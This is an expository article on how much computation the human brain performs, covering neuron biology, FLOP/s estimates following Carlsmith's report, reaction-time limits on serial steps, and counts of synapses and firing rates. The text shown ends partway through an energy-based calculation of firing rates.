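# How much computation the human brain performs: signal speed, reaction times and the complexity of neurons

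## What neurons do and what it means to measure their computation

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals, and a similar number of other cells. Since at least the 1950s, scientists and engineers have tried to express the brain's computation in the units they use for computers, usually operations per second. Their published estimates differ by a factor of a billion or more, partly because they disagree about the biology, especially how much computation a single neuron performs, and partly because they use the same terms for different quantities.

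*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) surveys these estimates for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and devoted an appendix to what such a number could mean. He trained in philosophy, and he describes the science as very far from settled. Any such number depends on assumptions about what a neuron does.

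### One signal, from synapse to synapse

The body of a neuron is called the soma. Dendrites branch out from it and collect most of the incoming signals. The axon, a single long fibre that splits into many branches towards its end, carries signals away. Molecular pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride ions different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. The membrane also contains ion channels, proteins that change the voltage when they open and let particular ions through.

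A neuron sends a signal along its axon as a spike (or action potential), a brief electrical pulse. The spike travels to an axon terminal that sits against a dendrite of a second neuron. The contact between the two cells is called a synapse, and a thin gap, the synaptic cleft, separates them. When the spike arrives, it opens channels in the terminal that let calcium in. The calcium sometimes causes small sacs of neurotransmitter, a signalling chemical, to merge with the terminal's membrane and empty into the gap. The molecules drift across and bind to receptors on the dendrite, which opens channels there and briefly changes the voltage of that patch of dendrite. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is called a synaptic event, and the most common way to estimate the brain's computation starts by counting these events.

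Excitatory synapses raise the second neuron's voltage towards the level at which it fires, while inhibitory synapses counteract this. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of a synapse's effect in one number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse. These changes are called synaptic plasticity, and many neuroscientists treat them as the main way the brain stores what it learns.

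The small voltage change then spreads along the dendrite towards the soma. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* (Stingl, Draguhn and Both, 2024) compares the dendrite, as a first approximation, to a leaky electrical cable. The signal shrinks and broadens as it travels, so an input far from the soma tends to arrive weaker and slower than one nearby. Many neurons partly compensate for this, for instance with stronger synapses further out. A neuron in the central nervous system typically has thousands or tens of thousands of synapses, and most of them contribute little individually.

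Voltages from all over the dendritic tree combine at the axon initial segment, the first stretch of the axon. If the total crosses a threshold, voltage-sensitive channels open there and the neuron fires a spike. Channels further along the axon regenerate the spike as it travels, so it keeps its height. The spike travels into every branch of the axon, and the sequence starts again at each terminal.

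Neurons influence each other in other ways, such as through direct electrical junctions and chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, but nearly all the estimates start from the route just described.

### The artificial unit and the point neuron

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts reduced the neuron to a simple threshold element and showed that a network of such elements can carry out the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. The artificial unit in today's neural networks descends from theirs. It computes

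y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant that shifts the threshold, and f is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice for f returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs 1, 0.5 and 2, weights 0.4, −1 and 0.3, and b = −0.2, the sum is 0.3 and so is the output. If the second input rises to 1, the sum falls to −0.2, so the output is zero. The negative weight acts like an inhibitory synapse.

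A unit with n inputs needs n multiplications and n additions each time it runs, plus the operations needed to compute f. With 10,000 inputs, roughly the number of synapses on a large neuron, that is 20,000 arithmetic operations, not counting f. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) observes that modern AI systems rely almost exclusively on units of this type.

The formula does not include time. The unit turns one set of numbers into a single number and stores nothing for the next calculation. In a real neuron, two inputs a couple of milliseconds apart can add up to trigger a spike, but the same inputs half a second apart would not, because the first voltage change leaks away before the second input arrives. The unit also doesn't fire spikes, and its output at best resembles an average firing rate.

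A point neuron with a voltage can capture this. The simplest common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, follows one voltage V for the whole cell:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I(t)

I(t) is the weighted sum of the inputs arriving at time t, expressed as a voltage, V₀ is the resting voltage, and τ sets how quickly V leaks back to rest. When V reaches a threshold the model records a spike and resets V. A computer runs the model by advancing V in small time-steps, often a millisecond or less, so the cost depends on how many steps it takes each second as well as on the number of inputs. (Machine-learning papers often use "point neuron" for the artificial unit too, since its inputs also meet in one place. For counting operations the difference between a formula and a voltage that runs through time matters enough to keep two names.)

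The point neuron still ignores where on the dendrites each input arrives. Stingl and colleagues show why this matters with an example in which the dendrites are only passive cables. Two excitatory inputs, x₁ and x₂, arrive on different branches. An active inhibitory synapse on the first branch can cancel x₁ and leave x₂ almost unchanged. The result is roughly x₁(1 − z) + x₂, where z is the strength of the inhibition. No weighted sum can produce this result, because it multiplies x₁ by z. Dendrites also contain voltage-sensitive channels, which make nearby inputs interact much more strongly.

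A model may not need more arithmetic per synapse to make up for what the simple unit omits. In *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the units of a standard image-recognition network with branched ones. Each branch formed its own weighted sum and passed it through its own nonlinear function, and the unit added up the results. They gave the units 4, 16 or 64 branches and cut the number of units so that the total number of weights, and the total computation, stayed the same. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was about equal as long as the branched network kept at least a quarter as many units as the original. The branches reduced communication between units but added little or no learning capacity. On this evidence, a branched neuron is equivalent to several artificial units, and a count based on synapses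 would already include most of its computation. However, the branches in the experiment had no voltages, no timing and no influence on one another, so the result applies to a highly simplified dendrite.

Carlsmith found that some experts start from simple models that have had some success and want strong reasons to add anything, while others start from the full biophysics and want strong reasons to leave anything out. A reader can often predict an author's estimate from this starting point alone. The data that would decide between simple and detailed models were mostly missing when Carlsmith wrote his report, because nobody could record from all of a neuron's synapses at once, let alone stimulate them all.

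### Measuring in FLOP/s

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s means FLOPs per second. The V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, a project that cost about $1 billion, performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

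The brain does not perform floating-point operations (FLOPs), since it has no numbers in floating-point format and no circuit that multiplies them. Voltages adding up in a dendrite resemble addition, but much of what happens in a neuron doesn't correspond to any single arithmetic operation, and a computer may need several to describe it. Counting events in the brain instead gives a total that depends on which events are counted. Ion channels open and close far more often than spikes arrive at synapses, so counting channel openings gives a far larger number, but this isn't evidence that the brain is more capable.

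An estimate in FLOP/s therefore describes how many operations per second a computer would need to do what the brain does. Carlsmith defines "what the brain does" by inputs and outputs, such as reading the description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour, or reviewing a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* within a week. This definition leaves open whether the machine would be conscious. He also assumes that a sufficiently powerful ordinary computer can perform such tasks in principle. Most scientists accept this, but a minority, including the physicist Roger Penrose, dispute it.

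### "Equivalent to the brain"

Carlsmith compares asking how many FLOP/s are equivalent to the brain to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. Bricks can make a bridge, but the question has no answer until someone specifies what the bricks have to match. He sorts the possible meanings of the question about the brain into four groups.

The simplest meaning is the amount of computation needed to **do the brain's tasks by any method**. This is hard to estimate because it depends on the most efficient algorithm that could exist, and brains and present AI systems are only indirect evidence about that.

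Measuring the computation needed to do the brain's tasks in a brain-like way requires deciding how brain-like the method must be. One program might copy only the division of labour between the two hemispheres and do everything within each hemisphere with as little computation as possible. Another might simulate every molecule. The amounts of computation would differ by many orders of magnitude, with no obvious place to draw a line between them. The same difficulty arises with machines that engineers understand completely. One can describe how the MOS 6502, a microprocessor, runs the game Donkey Kong in terms of its transistors, its logic gates or its overall architecture, and Carlsmith sees no reason to call any one of these levels *the* algorithm. He also uses a check from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which is that a way of measuring the brain should give about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s when applied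 to a V100 GPU. A method that counted the computation needed to simulate every transistor would give a vastly higher figure.

Another measure is the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks with a system that some process could find, such as machine-learning training, human engineering or a search that resembles evolution. This includes the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems with the brain's abilities will use, which bears most directly on when such systems will arrive. Estimating that figure requires predicting which kinds of training produce which abilities, and the anatomy of neurons is little help with this.

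**Other analogies with computers.** People speak of the operations per second that the brain "performs", but this again raises the problem of choosing what to count. A more promising approach is to measure the brain by the FLOP/s needed for the hardest task that an ideally skilled programmer could get it to do. This approach passes the V100 check, but it is unclear which interventions would count as programming a brain and which as rebuilding it.

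Carlsmith's target is looser. He looks for a number of FLOP/s that is enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. In the bridge example, he works out how many bricks do the job of a given amount of steel and concludes that, say, 100,000 bricks will make a bridge. The minimum is then no higher than 100,000, but it could be far lower, because the old bridge is only one way to cross a river and another design might need far fewer bricks. A machine that did the brain's tasks with a hundredth of the estimated compute would therefore not refute the estimate, which claims only that the amount is sufficient. A high estimate is also poor evidence that machines *need* that much, and Carlsmith remarks that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is strictly required. Christiano expects the sufficient and required amounts to be close for at least some tasks,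 those on which the brain uses most of its resources and works near the highest possible efficiency. Carlsmith did not investigate that claim.

### Memory, bandwidth and training

Besides speed, a computer needs enough memory to store its data and enough bandwidth to move that data to the arithmetic circuits in time. Otherwise, the circuits sit idle. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation on the scale of the human brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the wiring at every time-step. Fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can also take roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them, according to figures cited by Wu and colleagues.

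Estimates in FLOP/s usually assume adequate memory and bandwidth, so they can greatly understate the hardware needed. Ten V100s together supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not to be enough. But storing one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would take about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. The estimates must also rule out unrealistically large amounts of memory, because a machine with enough memory could look up every answer in a table and do almost no arithmetic.

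Running a system and training it also take very different amounts of computation. Training, which sets the weights, involves running the system over and over. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. These figures are totals, whereas FLOP/s is a rate. A chip that sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would classify the picture in a ten-thousandth of a second and need more than a day for the training. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, played 4.9 million games against itself during training. Nearly all estimates of the brain's FLOP/s are for running. A computer that meets one of them could run a system as capable as the brain if somebody already had that system, but the estimate doesn't cover what it would take to produce it.

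AI forecasters took up the question because the brain was for a long time the only known system with human abilities, and so the only guide to how powerful a machine with those abilities would have to be. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil used estimates of the brain's computation to predict when computers would match it. Open Philanthropy wanted Carlsmith's numbers for his colleague Ajeya Cotra to use in forecasting when it would become feasible to train a machine with human abilities.

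## Signal speed and reaction times: how many steps in a row the brain can take

Estimating the brain's FLOP/s requires some idea of how fast its parts work, and they are slow compared with electronics. Physiologists have timed events in single neurons, and psychologists have timed people's responses to sights and sounds. Dividing a response time by the time one neuron needs gives a limit on serial depth, the number of processing steps that must happen one after another. Serial depth differs from the total number of operations because billions of neurons can be active during the same step.

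### How fast one neuron can respond

*How the brain keeps time*, an essay that compares timing in brains and computers, gives typical figures for spikes, axons and synapses. *Spiking Neurons and Central Executive Control* gives values for some slower electrical properties, which Stewart and Eliasmith needed to simulate decision-making.

| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of a spike | about 1 millisecond (ms) | *How the brain keeps time* |
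| Refractory period, the pause after a spike in which the neuron cannot fire again | 2 ms (a setting in their model) | Stewart and Eliasmith |
| Firing rate | commonly up to the low hundreds per second, at most about 1,000 | *How the brain keeps time* |
| Delay at a chemical synapse | 1 to 5 ms | *How the brain keeps time* |
| Time constant of the current at a synapse | AMPA receptors 1 to 10 ms, GABA-A about 10 ms, NMDA 50 to 150 ms | Stewart and Eliasmith |
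| Membrane time constant | about 20 ms | Stewart and Eliasmith |
| Conduction speed along axons | 0.5 to 100 metres per second | *How the brain keeps time* |

(AMPA and NMDA receptors are the main fast and slow types at excitatory synapses. GABA-A receptors are a common type at inhibitory ones.)

Estimates of a neuron's highest firing rate differ. A spike lasting 1 ms would allow up to 1,000 spikes a second, but a refractory period of 2 ms keeps the rate below 500. The difference matters little in practice, because neurons rarely fire that fast for more than a few spikes in a row.

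Spikes travel fastest in thick axons coated with myelin, a fatty insulator that lets a spike travel further before the membrane has to regenerate it, and slowest in thin axons without myelin. At 0.5 metres per second, a spike covers a millimetre in 2 ms, which is acceptable between neighbouring neurons, but takes 200 ms to cover 10 centimetres. At 100 metres per second, it covers the same 10 centimetres in 1 ms.

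The membrane time constant is the τ of the leaky integrate-and-fire model, and at 20 ms it looks like the worst bottleneck in the table. But a neuron doesn't have to wait that long before it fires. If a steady input would eventually raise the voltage by an amount A above rest, the rise after time t is

V(t) = A(1 − e^(−t/τ))

The neuron fires when V reaches the threshold θ, which happens at t = −τ ln(1 − θ/A). With A = 1.1θ, an input barely strong enough to trigger a spike, the neuron takes 48 ms to fire. With A = 2θ it takes 14 ms, and with A = 5θ it takes 4.5 ms. A strongly driven neuron therefore responds in a fraction of its time constant. The synapse adds about a millisecond, so the delay from one neuron's spike to the next neuron's is several milliseconds. According to the essay, a transistor switches in about 5 nanoseconds, so crossing a chemical synapse takes a signal 200,000 to a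 million times as long.

### Where the time goes in a reaction

Psychologists timed mental operations long before anyone could record from single neurons in a behaving animal. Posner (2005), in *Timing the Brain*, traces the method to Franciscus Donders. In 1868 Donders measured how long people took to make one fixed response to one fixed stimulus. He then measured the same response when either of two stimuli might appear, and took the extra time as the time needed to tell them apart. Finally, he added a second possible response and subtracted again to estimate the time needed to choose between responses. The method assumes that adding a stage does not change the others, which is not always true.

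People move their gaze in quick jumps called saccades, two or three every second. When a small target on a screen jumps to one side, the eyes take about 200 ms to start moving, and the movement itself takes about 30 ms. *The Slowness of Reaction Time*, a book chapter about this delay, adds up the unavoidable delays along the most direct route from the eye to the eye muscles, which runs through the superior colliculus, a structure at the back of the brainstem.

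The light receptors in the eye account for perhaps 30 ms. The signal's route is about 10 centimetres long, so even at 10 metres per second conduction takes no more than 10 ms. Ten synapses at 1 ms each add another 10 ms, and the muscles need about 10 ms to develop tension. The total is about 60 ms. Experiments on monkeys support this estimate. Neurons in the colliculus respond about 40 ms after a visual stimulus, and electrical stimulation of the colliculus produces a saccade (a rapid eye movement) after about 20 ms. A typical reaction of 200 ms therefore includes roughly 140 ms that these sensory and motor delays don't account for.

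The chapter attributes the remaining time to a decision ("Reaction time is decision time"). The colliculus contains a map of where things are, but its neurons don't respond to shape or colour, so it can't pick out the object worth looking at. Areas of the cortex do that, and until they finish, inhibitory pathways suppress the colliculus. The chapter also points out that the delay varies randomly from one trial to the next, which is hard to explain by conduction along nerves.

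The number of steps in a row that the brain can take in those 140 ms depends on what the decision involves. Signals have to pass through several areas of the cortex, and each crossing adds a step. But for some of that time, the same neurons may be accumulating noisy evidence until one option is far enough ahead, which takes time without adding a different operation. Dividing a reaction time by a neuron's response time therefore gives the maximum number of steps, and the real number may be much smaller.

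### The hundred-step argument

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used this kind of division in an argument about how the mind must work. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) restate it briefly in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*. Here is the argument with its unstated premise added.

1. People can name a picture, or judge whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second.

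2. The basic computing speed of a neuron is a few milliseconds. (The round number in the conclusion corresponds to 5 ms.)

3. A step that uses the result of an earlier step cannot begin until that result arrives.

4. So the brain makes these judgements in about 100 steps in a row.

The best AI programs of the 1980s needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were much less general. Feldman and colleagues concluded that the brain does many things at once, and that models of the mind should too. They also estimated that a neuron can pass on a few bits at most, because it can fire only a few times in the time available and its timing is noisy. They concluded that neurons cannot send each other complicated messages, and that most of what the brain knows must lie in the pattern of connections. The school of modelling that started from this idea is called connectionism.

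Feldman and colleagues use the Necker cube as an example of a computation with few steps. It is a wire-frame drawing of a cube that viewers can see in two ways, with either of two corners in front. When a viewer's perception switches from one to the other, which takes less than a second, the apparent depth of every corner and edge reverses. Feldman and colleagues modelled this with 26 units and 138 links. Each unit represents one piece of an interpretation, such as one corner being nearer than another. It excites units that represent compatible pieces and inhibits those that represent conflicting ones. All the units update together, so the network can settle on a consistent interpretation without trying the possibilities one at a time.

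The figure of a hundred steps is best read as an order of magnitude. Its least certain premise is the duration of a step. The limit would be 500 steps if each took 1 ms, and 25 if each took 20 ms, the membrane time constant. The half-second also includes time in the sense organs and muscles. Subtracting the 60 ms from the eye-movement example leaves 88 steps of 5 ms, and speaking the name of a picture probably takes more time in the muscles than moving the eyes.

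It is also unclear what counts as a step. In lecture notes on the argument, Ron Mallon gives the example of pressing the print button on a computer, which is one step to the user but makes the machine carry out many smaller ones, a letter at a time. Nor does anything obviously divide the brain's activity into steps. Most processors have a central clock that times the steps of every circuit. *How the brain keeps time* considers such a clock unlikely in the brain, because its signal could take many tens of milliseconds to reach distant regions and would reach near ones much earlier. *Computational Models for Generic Cortical Microcircuits* notes that most theories of the cortex divide computation into discrete steps, whereas the circuits appear to change continuously.

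The argument doesn't require a clock if a step means one neuron influencing the next. The limit is then on how many neurons a signal can pass through, one after another, in the time available. It doesn't restrict how many operations each neuron performs. Each of the branched units that Wu and colleagues tested, for instance, performs two operations in sequence. If real dendrites do something similar, a chain of a hundred neurons could perform two hundred or more operations in sequence.

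The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a different objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They defended the classical view that thinking consists of applying rules to symbols, much as a computer program does. They argued that the hundred-step limit concerns only how the brain implements the mind's program, so it rules out the absurd idea that brains run programs in the same way as electronic computers but leaves open what the program is. They added that the firing of neurons might not be the relevant physical event, in which case the limit "excludes nothing". Chater and Oaksford quote this objection and answer it in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990).

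Chater and Oaksford answered with an algorithm that adds two numbers by repeatedly subtracting 1 from the second and adding 1 to the first until the second is zero. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in less than a second, but this method would take them a million steps, so the 100-step limit excludes it. The limit would still exclude it if neurons had some faster way of computing that raised the limit to 1,000 or 10,000 steps. This seems right to the extent that each subtraction has to wait for the one before. When there is a deadline, hardware does constrain the choice of algorithm, even if it doesn't single one out.

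Mallon's other objection is a stronger challenge to the argument against classical programs. Symbolic programs can also run in parallel, so the familiar ones may have taken millions of steps in sequence only because of the computers of the time. Chater and Oaksford accept that a parallel version might exist in principle, but they want to see one that works within the limit. The dispute is about which kind of program the brain runs, not how many neurons can fire in sequence in half a second.

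### Telling animals from other pictures in 150 ms

The half-second in the hundred-step argument is a behavioural time, so it includes the time taken to move a muscle. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, looked for an earlier sign that the brain had made a judgement. Adults saw photographs that were new to them, each for 20 ms, and had to decide whether each one contained an animal. This was a go/no-go task, in which people respond to one kind of picture and hold still for the other. Electrodes on the scalp recorded event-related potentials, small voltages that experimenters usually average over many trials to separate the response to a stimulus from other activity.

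About 150 ms after a picture appeared, a negative voltage began to develop over the front of the head, but only on no-go trials. By then, the brain must therefore have begun to distinguish pictures with an animal from those without. Thorpe and colleagues concluded that the visual processing takes less than 150 ms. In tasks of this kind, people are typically right about 94% of the time and respond after 400 to 450 ms on average, so most of the reaction time comes after the first sign of a judgement. When people answer by moving their eyes instead, saccades towards an animal can begin after as little as 120 ms.

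Practice does not seem to shorten the processing. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on a subset of the photographs for three weeks, and they categorised new scenes just as fast as familiar ones. If people had recognised new scenes through a long search and familiar ones through a short cut, they should have categorised the familiar ones faster. Fabre-Thorpe and colleagues interpreted this to mean that the number of stages cannot be reduced.

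If each step takes 5 ms, a signal can pass through 30 neurons in a row in 150 ms. The actual number of stages is probably lower. If there are ten between the eye and the frontal signal, each has 15 ms. A neuron firing at 100 spikes a second produces one spike every 10 ms, so it has time for only one or two before the next stage has to respond. Delorme, Fabre-Thorpe and Thorpe (1998), in *Learning and the Speed of Visual Processing*, argue that this casts doubt on the classical view that neurons communicate through their firing rates, since one or two spikes are too few to convey a rate.

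The inference is stronger for single neurons than for groups. A thousand neurons firing at 100 spikes a second produce about 1,000 spikes in 10 ms, so a neuron that receives input from all of them could respond to their average rate almost at once. The stages also overlap, since a neuron near the eye keeps firing while later stages respond to its first spike, and its later spikes can still refine the result. So the 15 ms limits what the first wave of signals can carry through the visual system. Whether the brain mainly uses firing rates or the timing of spikes is a separate question.

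The result suggests that recognition takes few steps in a row. ResNet-152, the image classifier discussed earlier, passes each picture through 152 layers in sequence, about five times the 30 steps that fit into 150 ms. The timing of the visual system is good reason to expect a wide network with few layers, but the width can't be worked out from timing alone.

### From the number of steps to the number of operations

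The width matters a great deal. With steps of 5 ms the brain can take 200 of them a second. If each of its 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses passed on a signal at every step, the number of connection updates per second would be between

200 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁶

and

200 × 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10¹⁷

If each update counts as one multiplication and one addition, as in the artificial unit, the total is 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The upper figure is about what the supercomputer Fugaku can do. Even the half-second judgement, with its hundred steps, allows time for 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ updates. Slow neurons limit the brain to few steps in a row, but so many updates can happen in parallel at each step that this slowness is no evidence that the brain computes little.

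The calculation also doesn't show that the brain computes this much. Real neurons fire far less than 200 times a second on average, so nearly all the synapses are idle at any step. An estimate of the signals actually sent must be based on measured firing rates.

The result is a ceiling only if one update per synapse per step is the right thing to count. If a computer needs 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal, the ceiling rises accordingly. It also rises if a model has to follow the voltage in every stretch of dendrite between spikes. Reaction times can't settle whether a model needs this much detail, because they measure how long a chain of neurons takes to respond, not how much arithmetic it takes to describe each neuron. Changing the length of the step has a smaller effect. A 1 ms step makes the ceiling five times higher, and a 15 ms step, the time available to each stage in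 the animal task above, makes it three times lower.

A computer can also do in sequence what the brain does in parallel. A circuit that performs one update every 5 nanoseconds could update a million synapses in turn during the 5 ms of a single neural step. About 10⁸ to 10⁹ such circuits could then keep up with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, if memory could supply the data in time. Feldman and colleagues recognised that electronic parts switch about a million times faster than neural ones, but they thought this speed did little to help computers match the brain's connections. Each neuron has thousands of connections, while a typical component on a chip at the time fed fewer than six others.

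### Slower thought as a chain of decisions

Most mental tasks take longer than half a second. Adding up a column of figures or planning a route involves a series of operations, which people seem to carry out one at a time even though their neurons work in parallel.

Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, tested where this restriction comes from by giving people two simple tasks in quick succession: deciding whether a number on a screen was larger or smaller than 45, and deciding whether a tone was high or low. One group did the number task first, and another did the tone task first. When two tasks come close together, the second answer is delayed. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period, which is unrelated to the refractory period of a neuron.

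Their model divides each task into perception, a decision and a response. Perception and response can overlap with any part of the other task, but only one decision can proceed at a time. Suppose that in both tasks perception takes 150 ms, the decision 200 ms and the response 150 ms, and that the second stimulus comes 50 ms after the first. The person has perceived the second stimulus by 200 ms, but the first decision doesn't end until 350 ms. The second decision then lasts until 550 ms and the response until 700 ms, which is 150 ms later than without the first task.

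The model also predicts that if the second stimulus took 100 ms longer to perceive, the second answer would come no later, because perception would still finish before the first decision did. A slower first decision would delay both answers. Carrying out the first response more slowly would delay only the first answer, because the second decision could already have begun.

Sigman and Dehaene varied each stage of the number task separately. They wrote the number in digits or in words, chose it close to 45 or far from it, and asked for one tap or two. When the number task came first, all 18 of the effects they tested agreed with the predictions. In another experiment, with the number task alone, requiring two taps instead of one added 249 ms to the average reaction time but hardly changed how much the times varied. Using numbers close to 45 added only 41 ms but increased the standard deviation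 by 19 ms. That pattern fits a decision in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. A close comparison takes longer because the evidence is weaker, and need not involve an extra kind of step.

In commenting on the experiment, however, Posner notes that many activities involve parallel processing and feedback, and that some combinations of tasks may be limited by a shared capacity rather than by the need to handle them strictly one at a time.

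In *The human Turing machine* (2011), Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues extended the account from one decision to a sequence of them. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads a symbol, applies a rule, changes its memory and repeats. In their theory, the rules correspond to competing groups of neurons. Sensory signals and the contents of memory feed all the groups at once, and activity builds up in each. The first group to reach a threshold triggers a burst of activity, which can start a movement, redirect attention or change what is in memory. The changed memory then favours a different rule, and the next round begins. Zylberberg and colleagues expect each round to take 100 to 250 ms, and suggest that the massive parallel work within each round makes up for the slow sequence.

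One of Zylberberg and colleagues' main pieces of evidence is a recording from the primary visual cortex of monkeys. The animals had to follow a curve on the screen to a coloured marker at its end, and then find a disc of the same colour. Neurons first responded to the picture after 41 ms. After 192 ms the activity for the correct curve and marker had risen above the rest, and after 435 ms the activity for the correct disc began to rise. Tracing and searching thus appeared as separate events about a quarter of a second apart. Zylberberg and colleagues present the theory as a conceptual sketch, with a computer simulation of part of it. They also report evidence that the steps can overlap. When people add 2 to a number and then compare the result with 5, they seem to start comparing before they have finished adding.

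Psychologists who write programs to imitate human thinking often use a shorter unit of time. ACT-R, one of the best-known such programs, applies if-then rules one at a time and allows 50 ms for each. Researchers originally chose that figure because it made the programs match human data. Stewart and Eliasmith tested whether it follows from the properties of neurons. They simulated about 2,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons that represented the current state, plus a small group for each rule, and had the network cycle through five states, from A to B and so on.

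Their simplest version took 27.5 ms per change, and with only three states it ended up representing all of them at once. They added inhibition between the rules, so that only one would apply, and a loop that kept the current state in memory when no rule applied. With synaptic time constants of 10 ms, about right for the GABA-A receptors common in the relevant part of the brain, the final version took 46.6 ms. The match with 50 ms is limited evidence, because other time constants gave other results and the two earlier versions were faster. A more robust finding is that using ten times as many neurons in the simplest version made the network more accurate but shortened the cycle by less than 2 ms.

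The simulation can also be used to check the 5 ms per step assumed in the hundred-step argument. In each cycle, a signal goes from the neurons that hold the state to those that apply a rule, and back again. These two crossings take 46.6 ms, or about 23 ms each. If groups of neurons generally need that long to influence each other reliably, the brain can take about 20 steps in a row in half a second. The visual system appears to be faster, so 20 is unlikely to be a general limit, but a hundred now seems too high for tasks that require competition and memory.

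The 50 ms of ACT-R and the 100 to 250 ms of Zylberberg and colleagues can be reconciled. ACT-R can apply a rule every 50 ms, but it often has to wait for something else, such as recalling a fact, which may take hundreds of milliseconds. Zylberberg and colleagues put the average interval between rules in ACT-R at about 200 ms.

The hundred-step limit thus applies to quick judgements, and longer tasks allow more steps in a row. In Carlsmith's example, a person writes a piece of software within an hour, which leaves time for up to 720,000 neural steps of 5 ms each, or 14,400 to 36,000 decisions at the pace Zylberberg and colleagues suggest. A programmer can also write down intermediate results and come back to them, so they don't have to hold a long chain of steps in memory all at once.

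## Counting signals at synapses

The ceiling worked out from reaction times assumes that every synapse passes on a signal 200 times a second. Most published estimates of the brain's computation use an average firing rate instead, and multiply three numbers:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × average firing rate × FLOPs per synaptic event

If 10¹⁴ synapses each receive one spike a second, and each spike takes 1 FLOP to process, the total is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Biologists can roughly measure the number of synapses and the firing rate, but the number of FLOPs per spike depends on how detailed a model of a synapse has to be.

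### Neurons and synapses

The usual figure for the number of neurons comes from a 2009 count by Azevedo and colleagues, which Carlsmith also relies on. They found 86.1 billion neurons, give or take 8.1 billion, and 84.6 billion other cells in the average brain of an adult man. They broke the tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that belonged to neurons and counted a sample.

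Such an exact figure is open to doubt because it comes from a handful of brains, all of them male, and the number of neurons can vary by 10 to 50% within a species. Neuroscientists have also been wrong about cell counts before. They long accepted that the brain has ten glial cells (its main cells other than neurons) for every neuron, until better counts put the ratio at about one to one. These doubts hardly matter for an estimate in FLOP/s, though, because a true average of 70 or 100 billion neurons would change the result by less than 20%, while the other factors are uncertain by ten times or more.

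Synapses are much harder to count. They are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so they show up only under an electron microscope, and they start to decay soon after death. Most estimates give an average of 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, or about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain.

The number of synapses per neuron varies widely around this average. About 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the total, are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which is important for movement. Most of those are granule cells, which have comparatively few synapses each. The cortex has only about 16 billion neurons. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar uses a total of 240 trillion synapses for the brain, and if nearly all of them were in the cortex, each cortical neuron would have an average of about 15,000. Multiplying the number of neurons in the whole brain by the number of synapses on a large cortical cell therefore gives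 an estimate that is too high.

### How often neurons fire

In slices of human cortex, one type of neuron reached 338 spikes a second. In living brains, however, most recorded rates fall between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second, and even these recordings probably overstate the average.

A fine electrode placed among neurons picks up the spikes of nearby cells, and the experimenter identifies each cell by its spikes. A cell that stays silent during the session is therefore left out of the average, which makes the average too high. Suppose that 10 out of 100 neurons fire at 5 Hz and the other 90 at 0.1 Hz. An experimenter who detects only the 10 faster ones will report 5 Hz, but the true average is 0.59 Hz. Carlsmith cites one estimate that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be silent in this sense. Other types of cell, such as the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum,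 are active most of the time, so the size of the error varies between brain regions.

Peter Lennie avoided the problem in 2003 by working from energy. Spikes are expensive, because after each one the cell has to pump ions back across its membrane, and the cortex has a limited supply of fuel. His figures, as Carlsmith reports them, allow a rough reconstruction of the calculation:

1. The cortex uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP, the molecule that supplies energy to cells, every minute. That is 5.7 × 10¹⁹ a second.

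2. About 13% of this goes on spiking itself, which leaves 7.4 × 10¹⁸ molecules a second for spikes. Much of the rest keeps up the resting voltages of neurons and glia.

3. One spike costs about 2.4 × 10⁹ molecules, so the cortex can afford 3.1 × 10⁹ spikes a second.

4. Divided among 16 billion neurons, that is 0.19 spikes a second each.

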